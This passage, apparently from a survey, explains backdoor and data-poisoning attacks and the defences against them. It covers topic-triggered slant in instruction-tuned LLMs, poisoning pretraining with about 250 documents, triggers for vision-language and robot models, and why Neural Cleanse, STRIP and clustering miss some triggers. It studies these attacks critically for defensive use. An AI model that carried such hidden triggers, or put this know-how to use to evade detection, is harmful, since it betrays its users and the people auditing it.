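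Writing style is an even vaguer trigger. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested questions rewritten in the style of the Bible. This trigger succeeded 60% to 86% of the time on four models, while a fixed word at the start of the question always worked. They point out that questions about pictures are neutral in tone, so a change of style alters little. Liang and colleagues also found style unreliable. Their rewriting changed fewer than seven characters per question on average, which left little style for a model to learn.

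The word "syntactic" is confusing here because papers use it in two senses. *StepTrigger* (2026) lists syntactic structures separately from rare tokens and phrases, so it uses the word to mean the grammar of a sentence. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues call any backdoor that depends on particular words "syntactically-triggered", including those that use Huang and colleagues' pairs of common words. "Surface-word trigger" is a clearer term for that broader sense.

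### Poisoning a topic

The topic of a request can be a trigger even if no two requests use the same wording. The main method is virtual prompt injection, which *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) introduced. Suppose the attacker wants a model to speak badly of a certain politician. A language model first writes many different questions about the politician. The attacker then adds a hidden instruction to each question, such as "describe this person negatively", and has a capable model answer. If t is a question, p the hidden instruction and M the model that answers, the poisoned answer is

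$$r=M(t\oplus p)$$

where ⊕ means joining the two texts. The training data pair r with t alone. Anyone who reads them finds ordinary questions with slanted answers, and neither the hidden instruction nor a description of the trigger. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer as if the instruction were there.

Das and colleagues compared this method with four others on Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any share of the fine-tuning data. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Another language model rated how negative the answers were from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.13. The table gives the average score over the three topics at two poisoning rates, each expressed as a share of the whole fine-tuning set.

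| Attack | Trigger | Source of the slanted answers | Score, 5% poisoned | Score, 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of common words | Surface words | Llama-2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX, which adjusts how the model represents the trigger words | Surface words | Llama-2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
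| Preference training, which rewards slanted answers over normal ones | Topic | Llama-2 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The table only partly supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that topic triggers are generally better at producing a negative slant. Virtual prompt injection has a clear lead at 5%, but it is also the only attack that uses answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, and the researchers suspect that this explains its lead. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same topics had no effect at 5%.

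The preference-training average of 0.33 at 5% is also misleading because it depends on one result of 0.61, for Joe Biden. That result came from a model whose accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 46% to 21%, below the score of about 25% expected from guessing. Most of the other attacked models stayed within a few points of 46%.

At 100%, the training set contains no ordinary answers. A high score could then mean that the model has become negative in general instead of learning a trigger, and a general-knowledge test would not detect this. A topic is also hard to separate from its name. Most questions about Joe Biden contain "Biden", so the model may have learned to react to the word instead of the topic. Testing it on questions that describe him without naming him would help show which it learned.

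None of the attacks made the answers much more favourable. The lowest score was 0.10, which is unsurprising because the original model already scored 0.13.

Das and colleagues also tried two defences. CROW retrains the model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer. It left much of the negative slant from virtual prompt injection in place and substantially lowered general-knowledge scores. CleanGen compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a trusted model and replaces suspicious tokens. It brought the scores of models with either kind of backdoor closer to the original, with little loss of knowledge. But the trusted model was the one the attacker had started from, which an ordinary user may not have. Running two models also doubles the computation.

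### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can also target pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large collection of web text. Poisoning even 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, which seems impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

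The trigger was a fixed string meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the string and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

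They then continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Strings that merely resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

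Manoj and Blum's formula for how many poisoned examples are sufficient also leaves out the amount of clean data, but the number grows with the model's flexibility. Souly and colleagues did not see the number actually needed grow as models got larger.

The result may not extend to topics, because they also occur in clean text. The fixed string presumably doesn't, so adding clean text doesn't weaken its association with the attacker's chosen output. Suppose, purely for illustration, that documents average 1,000 tokens and one in 100,000 is about a certain politician. The smallest model would train on about 12 million documents, 120 of them about the politician, so 250 poisoned ones would make up 68% of the documents on that topic. The largest would train on 260 million documents, including 2,600 on the politician, and the poisoned share would fall to 9%. An attacker might still succeed with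 9%, but keeping the number of poisoned documents constant would no longer keep the association between topic and answer constant. Very rare topics should behave more like the string.

### When the picture and the question disagree

Models that take both pictures and text allow a trigger that is in neither alone. In BadSem, the main attack of Zhong and colleagues, the trigger is a mismatch between the two. If someone asks about a red bus, the model answers normally when the bus in the picture is red, but gives the attacker's chosen word when it is blue.

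A program makes the poisoned examples by replacing the colour or object in a question with another. It then uses three models to check whether the new colour or object is in the picture, and keeps the example if at least two answer no. In a second version, the question stays the same and an image editor recolours or replaces the object.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 4.8%. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the four models and two collections of questions.

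| Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed word | 100% |
| White square in a fixed corner | 0.2–2.7% |
| White square in random places | 0.2–90.4% |
| Picture of a bomb blended over the image | 97.7–100% |
| Wrong colour in the question | 99.7–100% |
| Wrong object in the question | 99.2–99.9% |
| Recoloured object in the picture | 92.3–98.6% |
| Replaced object in the picture | 91.0–98.4% |

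The white square in a fixed corner almost always failed as a trigger, although similar patches work nearly perfectly on image classifiers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes images produces almost the same output with and without the square. Developers often leave that part unchanged during fine-tuning, so the rest of the model would have little information for detecting the square.

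The high rates for mismatches count an example as a success if at least one of several wrong colours or objects worked. If each of five attempts worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, 99% of the examples would count as successes. The researchers also measured success per attempt, which rose with the amount of poison and is the fairer figure to compare with a fixed trigger.

Models trained on edited pictures still gave the attacker's word more than 98.7% of the time when the picture was untouched and only the question was wrong. They had evidently learned something about the mismatch between picture and question, not just how to spot traces of editing. The poisoned examples share this mismatch, whereas the word "red" and red buses also appear in correctly answered examples.

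False activation rates on matching pictures and questions were mostly below 3%, though one model trained on recoloured pictures reached 6.8%. In ordinary use, real mismatches would be a bigger problem for the attacker. A child who calls every tablet an iPad or a colour-blind person who gets a colour wrong, both examples from Zhong and colleagues, could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Poisoned paintings, ordinary photographs

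An attacker often doesn't know what pictures the victim's users will submit. To simulate this, Liang and colleagues had an image generator redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style. They poisoned 5% of the redrawn set, fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on it and tested the triggers on ordinary photographs.

| Trigger | Success after expressionist training | Success after realist training |
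|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Blended picture | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Smooth pattern of low spatial frequency | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Warping | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pattern optimised on the model | 97.4% | 39.9% |

The patch worked well again when original pictures made up only a tenth of the training set, so it is not a poor trigger in itself. Liang and colleagues think the model had failed to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. If so, a model can learn a trigger's surroundings along with the trigger, as the networks in the study of moved squares learned the trigger's position.

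They tried to fix this with a yellow oval placed over the parts of the picture that matter most to the model's answer. On OpenFlamingo, the oval kept about 80% of its success rate when tested on ordinary photographs, compared with less than 20% for the patch. On BLIP-2, the oval kept 26% at best, while the plain patch had kept 94% in one test. A blended picture carried over better than the oval on all the models, but it is easy to see.

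Triggers built from special symbols kept working when language models had shortened or expanded the questions in the training data, but the style trigger was much more sensitive to these changes. Shortening or expanding the answers made most attacks more successful, possibly because it weakened the link between clean pictures and their correct descriptions more than the link between the trigger and "banana".

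### New synonyms and new kites

A trigger generalises further if it also works with words or pictures that never appeared in the poisoned examples. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, using language models that write short programs to control robots. The attack poisons some of the worked examples in the model's prompt rather than the training data, so the results are only indirect evidence about poisoned training.

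The examples contained the trigger words "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully", which worked 90% to 100% of the time on a small robot car. The model clearly responded to more than these exact words. Two related words that were not in the examples also worked, "tardily" 75% of the time and "slower" 85%, and misspellings such as "sloly" averaged 83%. The percentages for whole words are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 trials, so the gap between "carefully" at 90% and "tardily" at 75% may be only three trials.

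The feature that recurs across poisoned examples can be a meaning rather than a specific word, if the model already represents similar words in similar ways. "Tardily" appeared in none of the poisoned examples, but its meaning did. An auditor who searches the data for a suspicious word may therefore miss other words that activate the same backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also needed an object in front of the camera. In a task about comparing pictures, they used a kite and tested five different pictures of kites. The attack succeeded 86.9% of the time on average. This is little evidence of what the language model had learned, because the program it writes calls a function supplied by the attacker, and that function uses the robot's own object detector to check for a kite, so any kite the detector recognises can serve as the object.

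A test with a full-sized self-driving vehicle used the same arrangement. The driver told the vehicle to go straight slowly and stop behind a box, and the object was a picture of a dog in a helmet, about the size of a sheet of office paper. The vehicle hit the cardboard boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the picture present, and always stopped when it was absent. In the other two runs, the detector failed to recognise the picture because of its distance and angle.

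### Potted plants, plaid shirts and starting poses

Newer attacks plant the backdoor directly in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes everyday triggers, such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. The attacker adds the object to recorded demonstrations and replaces the correct movements with harmful ones. The triggers are visual because, according to the paper, these models often rely mostly on the images and react only weakly to subtle changes in wording.

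Potted plants are about as common as jeans or chairs, so an attacker may want to require a second condition. The trigger for *BackdoorVLA*, an attack in *AttackVLA* (2025), combines a physical object in view with a particular phrase in the instruction. When both are present, the robot carries out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The researchers applied the attack in simulation and on real robots.

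Other attacks need no visible object. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a slight change in the robot's starting pose. In one task, a robot that normally puts a small block into a cup fails when it starts from the altered pose. *StepTrigger* uses the way a legged robot touches the ground as its trigger. Both triggers are in the robot's own body, so a search through its camera images would miss them.

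The trigger in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) combines an altered starting pose with a faint pattern over the camera images. In each poisoned recording, about 58% of the frames have both and train the robot to fail. Another 21% have only the pose, and the remaining 21% have only part of the pattern. The frames in these two groups keep the correct movements, so like the counterexamples of Huang and colleagues, they train the model not to respond to an incomplete trigger.

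## How the kind of trigger decides which defences work

Every defence against backdoors assumes something about the trigger, for instance that it is small or looks the same each time, and so misses some triggers that don't fit. A search through camera images, for example, misses a trigger in a robot's starting pose. The best-known defences date from 2018 and 2019, when most researchers used patches. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many of these defences work against a patch that an attacker reuses but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

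### The smallest patch that works

Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither its training data nor any image with the trigger. Trigger inversion, a defence for this situation, searches for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model give them all the same label. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and six co-authors published in 2019.

Neural Cleanse uses the mask m and pattern p that describe a patch. For each label t, a program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

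$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the model answers t for images with the pattern. The second adds up the entries of the mask, so it grows with the area that the pattern covers, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises size.

The search always finds something, because enough of the right pattern will push any image towards any label. In a clean model, this takes a patch of roughly the same size for every label. A planted patch is a shortcut to the target label, so the mask for that label should be much smaller than the others. Neural Cleanse scores each label by how far its mask size is from the median, divided by the typical distance. The typical distance is the median of all the distances times 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 counts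 as a sign of a backdoor if the label's mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 84, 85, 90 and 95 pixels. The median is 80, and the typical distance from it is 7.5 × 1.48, or about 11. The 12-pixel mask is 68 pixels below the median, so it scores 68 / 11, or about 6. The 60-pixel mask scores 1.8. If the target label's smallest trigger covered 62 pixels instead of 12, no label would score above 2 and the model would pass.

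A large trigger can therefore escape notice even when the search reconstructs it correctly. The size at which detection fails is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected a trigger covering 39% of a simple grey image in its inventors' tests, but that another group found poor results above 6%. The search also uses the same mask and pattern for every image, but a smile changes different pixels on every face, so there may be no single pattern to find.

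### Corner squares and browser logos

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the patterns that such a search returns by mistake. Many were very large or scattered over the picture, and some covered the very object that the network was supposed to recognise. Even the correct patterns often included surplus pixels around the real trigger. TABOR runs the same search with four penalties against these errors:

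- For large patterns, it penalises the size of the mask and any colour the pattern has outside it.
- For scattered patterns, it adds up the squared differences between neighbouring entries of the mask. A solid square of 36 pixels scores 24, while 36 separate pixels score 144.
- For blocking patterns, it blanks out the covered area and penalises the pattern if the network no longer recognises the object.
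- For surplus pixels, it shows the network the pattern on its own and penalises it if the network does not answer with the target label.

It also replaces the mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the pattern's size, how scattered it is and how well it passes these checks.

The penalties suit the triggers that Guo and colleagues expected. They considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, reasoning that a trigger in the middle would hide important details, such as the number on a speed-limit sign. They tested squares and the Firefox logo, each in two corners and five sizes, on German road signs and 50 classes from ImageNet. The table shows how closely the reconstructed area matched the real trigger, averaged over ten networks per row. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap.

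| Images and trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs, white square | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Road signs, Firefox logo | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, black square | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, Firefox logo | 0.09 | 0.21 |

(The averages correct one published score that does not match the figures behind it, and count three complete misses as 0.)

Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and mistook a clean network for a poisoned one, whereas TABOR correctly identified which networks were poisoned in every case. However, TABOR usually also flagged labels that nobody had targeted, and the results list only one clean network for each dataset, which is too few to estimate how often TABOR would raise a false alarm. When two triggers shared a target label, both methods found only one of them. After the researchers retrained the network to ignore that trigger,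 TABOR found the other one on the road signs but not on ImageNet.

TABOR's assumption about corners seems especially unsuited to faces. Worn objects work best as triggers when they are on the face, and blanking out the area covered by sunglasses removes the eyes. If the network then fails to recognise the person, TABOR penalises the correct trigger. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

### Outliers among the training images

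A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned images directly. Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Mądry from 2018, assumes that poisoned images differ inside the network from clean images with the same label. For each image with a given label, the program takes the network's internal representation h. It finds the direction v in which these representations vary most, and scores each image by its distance from the average h̄ along that direction:

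$$s=\lvert v\cdot(h-\bar h)\rvert$$

If the images under a label include both real photographs of a person and photographs of strangers with a patch, the difference between the two groups should account for most of the variation. The poisoned images then get high scores, and the defender removes them and trains a new network. If the two groups overlap, the direction of greatest variation may reflect something harmless, such as lighting, in which case the defender removes the wrong images.

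Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, also dates from 2018 and makes a similar assumption. It records which neurons in a late layer activate for each training image, compresses each record to a few numbers, and divides the images under each label into clusters. Poisoned images should form a separate cluster if the trigger activates its own neurons. If the trigger activates much the same neurons as ordinary features, the clusters mix clean and poisoned images, and removing one discards clean data but leaves much of the poison.

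STRIP, a 2019 method by Gao, Xu and colleagues, checks images as they arrive at the finished network. It blends the incoming image with many random clean ones and measures how uncertain the network's answers are, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log_2 a_i$$

where a_i is the probability of label i. The entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one label, and 2 if it divides its probability equally among four. Blending normally confuses the network, so STRIP treats a low average entropy as evidence of a trigger that forces the same answer regardless of the rest of the picture. This requires the trigger to remain visible after blending. If it fades, the triggered image looks as uncertain as a clean one and STRIP lets it through.

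### Sunglasses, tattoos and coloured dots

Before *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, researchers had tested all four defences only on digital triggers. In that paper, Wenger and colleagues ran the inventors' own code on face-recognition networks. The trigger was a worn object, and 25% of the whole training set was poisoned. Three of them had also worked on Neural Cleanse, so they are unlikely to have got these results by misusing it.

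The table gives the share of poisoned networks in which Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor, the share of poisoned training images that spectral signatures and activation clustering each found, and the share of incoming triggered images that STRIP caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44 ± 10% | 43 ± 26% | 34 ± 14% |
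| Sunglasses | 10% | 41 ± 7% | 47 ± 30% | 41 ± 24% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43 ± 6% | 54 ± 25% | 11 ± 7% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44 ± 7% | 48 ± 24% | 21 ± 12% |
| White tape | 30% | 41 ± 8% | 41 ± 31% | 39 ± 17% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45 ± 9% | 42 ± 17% | 39 ± 18% |

The figures cover ten target people for each object, so 10% for Neural Cleanse presumably means one network in ten. Neural Cleanse did best on dot stickers and tape, which are small, plain marks and so most resemble the patches it was designed for.

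Spectral signatures flagged 41% of the poisoned images, but when the researchers removed the flagged images and trained new networks, the attack's success rate fell by less than 2%. About 84 poisoned photographs remained, making up 16% of the training set, which was enough for most of these objects to work as triggers in the earlier tests.

Activation clustering was worse than it looks in the table, because it wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean images, a larger share than it flagged of poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to allow 5% false alarms, so its detection rates of 11% to 41% were better than chance, but still too low for secure access control.

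The researchers think STRIP fails because blending images makes a worn object hard to see, while a bright digital pattern stays visible. They attribute the failure of spectral signatures and activation clustering to overlap between clean and poisoned images inside the network. They compared how active each neuron was for clean and poisoned images. Depending on the object, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.86 in one late layer and 0.33 to 0.74 in a later one, where 1 would mean the same pattern of activity. They suggest that real objects resemble features that clean photographs already have, whereas digital patterns do not.

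This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. They give no correlation for a digital patch, so we can't tell whether these values are unusually high. Sunglasses also had the lowest correlation in both layers, yet spectral signatures found no more of the sunglasses photographs than of the others.

The amount of poison may be another cause. A method that looks for outliers presumably needs the poisoned images to be a minority under their label. In this experiment, they made up more than three quarters of the photographs labelled with the target's name, so the real photographs of the target were the outliers. Repeating the test with fewer poisoned photographs per name, or with a digital patch at the same rate, would help separate the effect of the object from that of the poisoning rate.

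### Smiles and raised eyebrows

Sarkar and colleagues tried the same defences on backdoors triggered by facial movements. They had only ten triggered test photographs for each movement, so the table gives counts for activation clustering and STRIP. The last column shows what remained of the attack after NNoculation, which retrains the network on a mixture of clean and noisy images to try to weaken any backdoor.

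| Movement | Found by activation clustering | Found by STRIP | Neural Cleanse named the right label | Success after retraining with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smile | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No | 70–90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes | 10–20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No | 20% |
| Slightly open mouth | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | No | 50% |

The 95% interval for a detection rate of 0 out of 10 extends to 28%, and the interval for 2 out of 10 runs from 6% to 51%. The open mouth was the only trigger that clearly stood out under more than one method. Its average score under spectral signatures was 43, compared with averages of 2 to 26 for the clean classes. Two photographs of narrowed eyes were also outliers, but otherwise the clean and poisoned photographs overlapped.

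Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label for the arched-eyebrows trigger, but this is weak evidence that it works on facial movements. It was right for only one of eight networks, four with movement triggers and four with photo-filter triggers, and guessing among ten labels would be right 0.8 times on average. The pattern it reconstructed for arched eyebrows looked like random noise and activated the backdoor in only 10% of the test images. The filters also violate another assumption, because Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that sends everyone to the target label, and the filters were supposed to work for only one person.

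Sarkar and colleagues count NNoculation as a failure in every case, because its inventors require an attack success rate below 10% and a loss of at most five percentage points of clean accuracy. NNoculation did almost nothing against the smile trigger, but the verdict seems too harsh for narrowed eyes, where the attack's success rate fell from 60% or 70% to 20% while accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 92% and 95%. A defence that reduces an attack this much is worth having, if a larger test confirms the result.

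They also tried adding noise to incoming photographs, expecting it to erase the trigger before the face. The noise corrected at most 20% of the photographs with a facial-movement trigger and lowered accuracy on clean photographs to between 22% and 26%. A smile is part of the face, so noise strong enough to hide it also hides the features that identify the person.

### Finding the hat in a catalogue

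A search for worn triggers can use the fact that people wear a limited range of things. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, combined trigger inversion with a catalogue of 50 accessories. It contained sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in several colours. The inversion step finds the change v that minimises

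$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+v),t)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\big]$$

where the total variation TV(v) grows with the number and strength of edges in the pattern, and the last term with its overall size. The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program then finds the place and size at which each accessory best matches the smudge, pastes the accessory there on clean photographs, and ranks the accessories by how often the network answers with the target label.

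The researchers poisoned 50 networks, each with a different accessory. The catalogue held similar objects, such as another model of red sunglasses, but not the same ones. They compared their search with brute force, which pastes every accessory at many places and sizes. The table shows how often one of the five top-ranked objects matched the real trigger in both kind and colour.

| Trigger | Guided search | Brute force |
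|---|---|---|
| One object, catalogue of 50 | 74% | 56% |
| One object, catalogue of 151 | 68% | 38% |
| Two objects at once | 20% | 0% |

Adding 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue hardly affected the guided search. The test with pairs of objects covered only ten networks, so 20% is two networks. The pairs that the search suggested still activated the backdoor in 89% of photographs on average. In one example, the suggested objects differed from the real ones only slightly in colour. An auditor could use such pairs to show that a network has a problem without knowing the exact trigger.

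Without the term for edges, the inversion step is equivalent to Neural Cleanse, and the catalogue search still named the right kind of object 66% of the time. This test was easier than the one in which Neural Cleanse failed on real sunglasses and bandanas. Although the paper's title refers to triggers that an attacker can wear, Raj and colleagues pasted the accessories onto photographs instead of using photographs of people wearing them, so the pixels varied less than they would in real use. They also gave the search the target label.

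To decide whether a network was poisoned, the program tried every label and raised an alarm if any accessory made the network give that label to more than 80% of photographs. On ten clean and ten poisoned networks, it detected 94% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones. Ten networks cannot give 94%, so the researchers must have counted in some other way. They suggest that the false alarms are accidental backdoors. If a green hat makes a clean network identify almost anyone as the same person, its owner should want to know. But the alarm flags too many clean networks to serve as evidence of poisoning.

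The method is also limited to the objects in its catalogue. It cannot test a smile or the colour of a car as a trigger, because neither can be pasted onto a photograph.

### Backdoors without a pattern to reconstruct

SODA, by Sun and colleagues, looks for a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. It uses causal analysis, changing the activity of internal neurons and measuring how the output changes. It scores each class from these measurements and treats an outlier as the likely target label. This assumes that most classes are clean and that a backdoor makes one class depend on the neurons in an unusual way.

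Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested SODA against a method of their own. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and knows exactly how the company is supposed to train the model. It can't just repeat the training and compare the results, because even honest training gives slightly different parameters each time. Instead, it trains a small pool of clean and poisoned models itself and measures whether the company's model θ is about as close to the clean models as they are to one another:

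$$s(\theta)=\operatorname{median}\{d(\theta,\theta_i)\}$$

Here the θ_i are the clean models in the pool and d is the distance between two models. The authority uses its own clean and poisoned models to choose the threshold for s above which it classifies a model as poisoned. To calculate d, it runs both models on the same images, finds the difference between their raw outputs for each image, and takes the standard deviation of these differences.

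The researchers tested 28 CIFAR-10 models, 14 clean and 14 poisoned, using the others to set the threshold for each one. The table shows how many models each method classified correctly. Guessing would get 14 right. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the model, which makes its outputs more stable.

| Method | Ordinary training | Mild adversarial training | Strong adversarial training |
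|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the pool, on test images | 26 | 28 | 28 |
| The same comparison with ModelDiff, an older distance | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| SODA | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| K-Arm, which searches for small triggers | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| SCALE-UP, which checks whether brightening an image changes the answer | 20 | 17 | 17 |

On Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs in ten classes, the comparison with the pool got 26, 28 and 26 right, while K-Arm got 14 each time. Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure after seeing the results of many alternatives on the same kinds of models, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. But with that measure fixed, the method also got 26 to 28 right on three other network designs.

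The comparison with SODA and K-Arm is not quite fair, because those tools do not need a pool of models trained on the same data. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually has no such pool and cannot build one. A regulator or a large customer could meet this requirement more easily.

"Semantic backdoor" also means something broader here than it did for green cars. The researchers added a whole group of CIFAR-100 pictures, such as related animals or household objects, to one CIFAR-10 class. Such a group has 2,500 training pictures, nearly 5% of the enlarged training set and a third of the enlarged class. Many of the poisoned classes became a catch-all for unfamiliar pictures, including ones that were not part of the backdoor. A change this broad is easier to notice by comparing models. Thirty relabelled green cars would probably alter the model much less, and the experiment does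 not show whether the method would detect them.

### What a data curator can check

These defences mostly examine a trained network. Someone who assembles the training data can also examine the photographs and labels, where a semantic trigger is easier to describe than it is inside the network. The table lists checks that follow from the results for each kind of trigger, though nobody has tested them together.

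| Kind of trigger | What to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels or a patch | Whether images under one label share the same pixels in the same place, and whether the frequency detector flags them | Marks whose position or appearance varies |
| Faint image-wide pattern | The frequency detector, after retraining on trusted images from the same source | Smooth patterns, and perhaps warps and tints |
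| Worn object | How often each accessory appears under each name, and whether all the faces under a name belong to one person | Objects that nobody thought to count |
| Expression or hairstyle | How often each one appears under each name | Subtle expressions with unreliable labels |
| Object or colour in the scene | Which objects and colours appear under a label that does not fit the picture | Features missing from the list |
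| Two features together | How often each pair appears under each label | Rare pairs, since 100 features make 4,950 pairs |

Some checks do not depend on the trigger. If the poisoned images are mislabelled, ranking images by how implausible their labels look, as Turner and colleagues did, should also expose a stranger in sunglasses labelled with someone else's name. Counting the images per label also helps, because several attacks on faces added at least as many poisoned photographs as the target had real ones, and sometimes far more. Removing the strongest feature also works without guessing what the trigger looks like, but it requires training thousands of models and may remove an ordinary feature instead. Text needs different checks, such as comparing a language model's word choices with those of a trusted model.

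To judge a count, the curator has to compare it with the number expected by chance. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, 298 showed sunglasses. Only four or five of those would carry the target's name if sunglasses had nothing to do with names, but 100 did. Counting this way doesn't reveal poison that keeps the correct labels and hides the object, as in the attack by Dao and colleagues, so the curator has to look for traces of the perturbation or check where the photographs came from.

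A striking count is a reason to look at the photographs, but it doesn't prove an attack, because some people wear the same glasses every day. If the photographs show someone other than the person named, the curator should remove them or correct the names. Only adding correctly labelled photographs of other people in glasses may not be enough. In the test with ten volunteers, the attacker's sunglasses worked almost every time, even though three people wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs.
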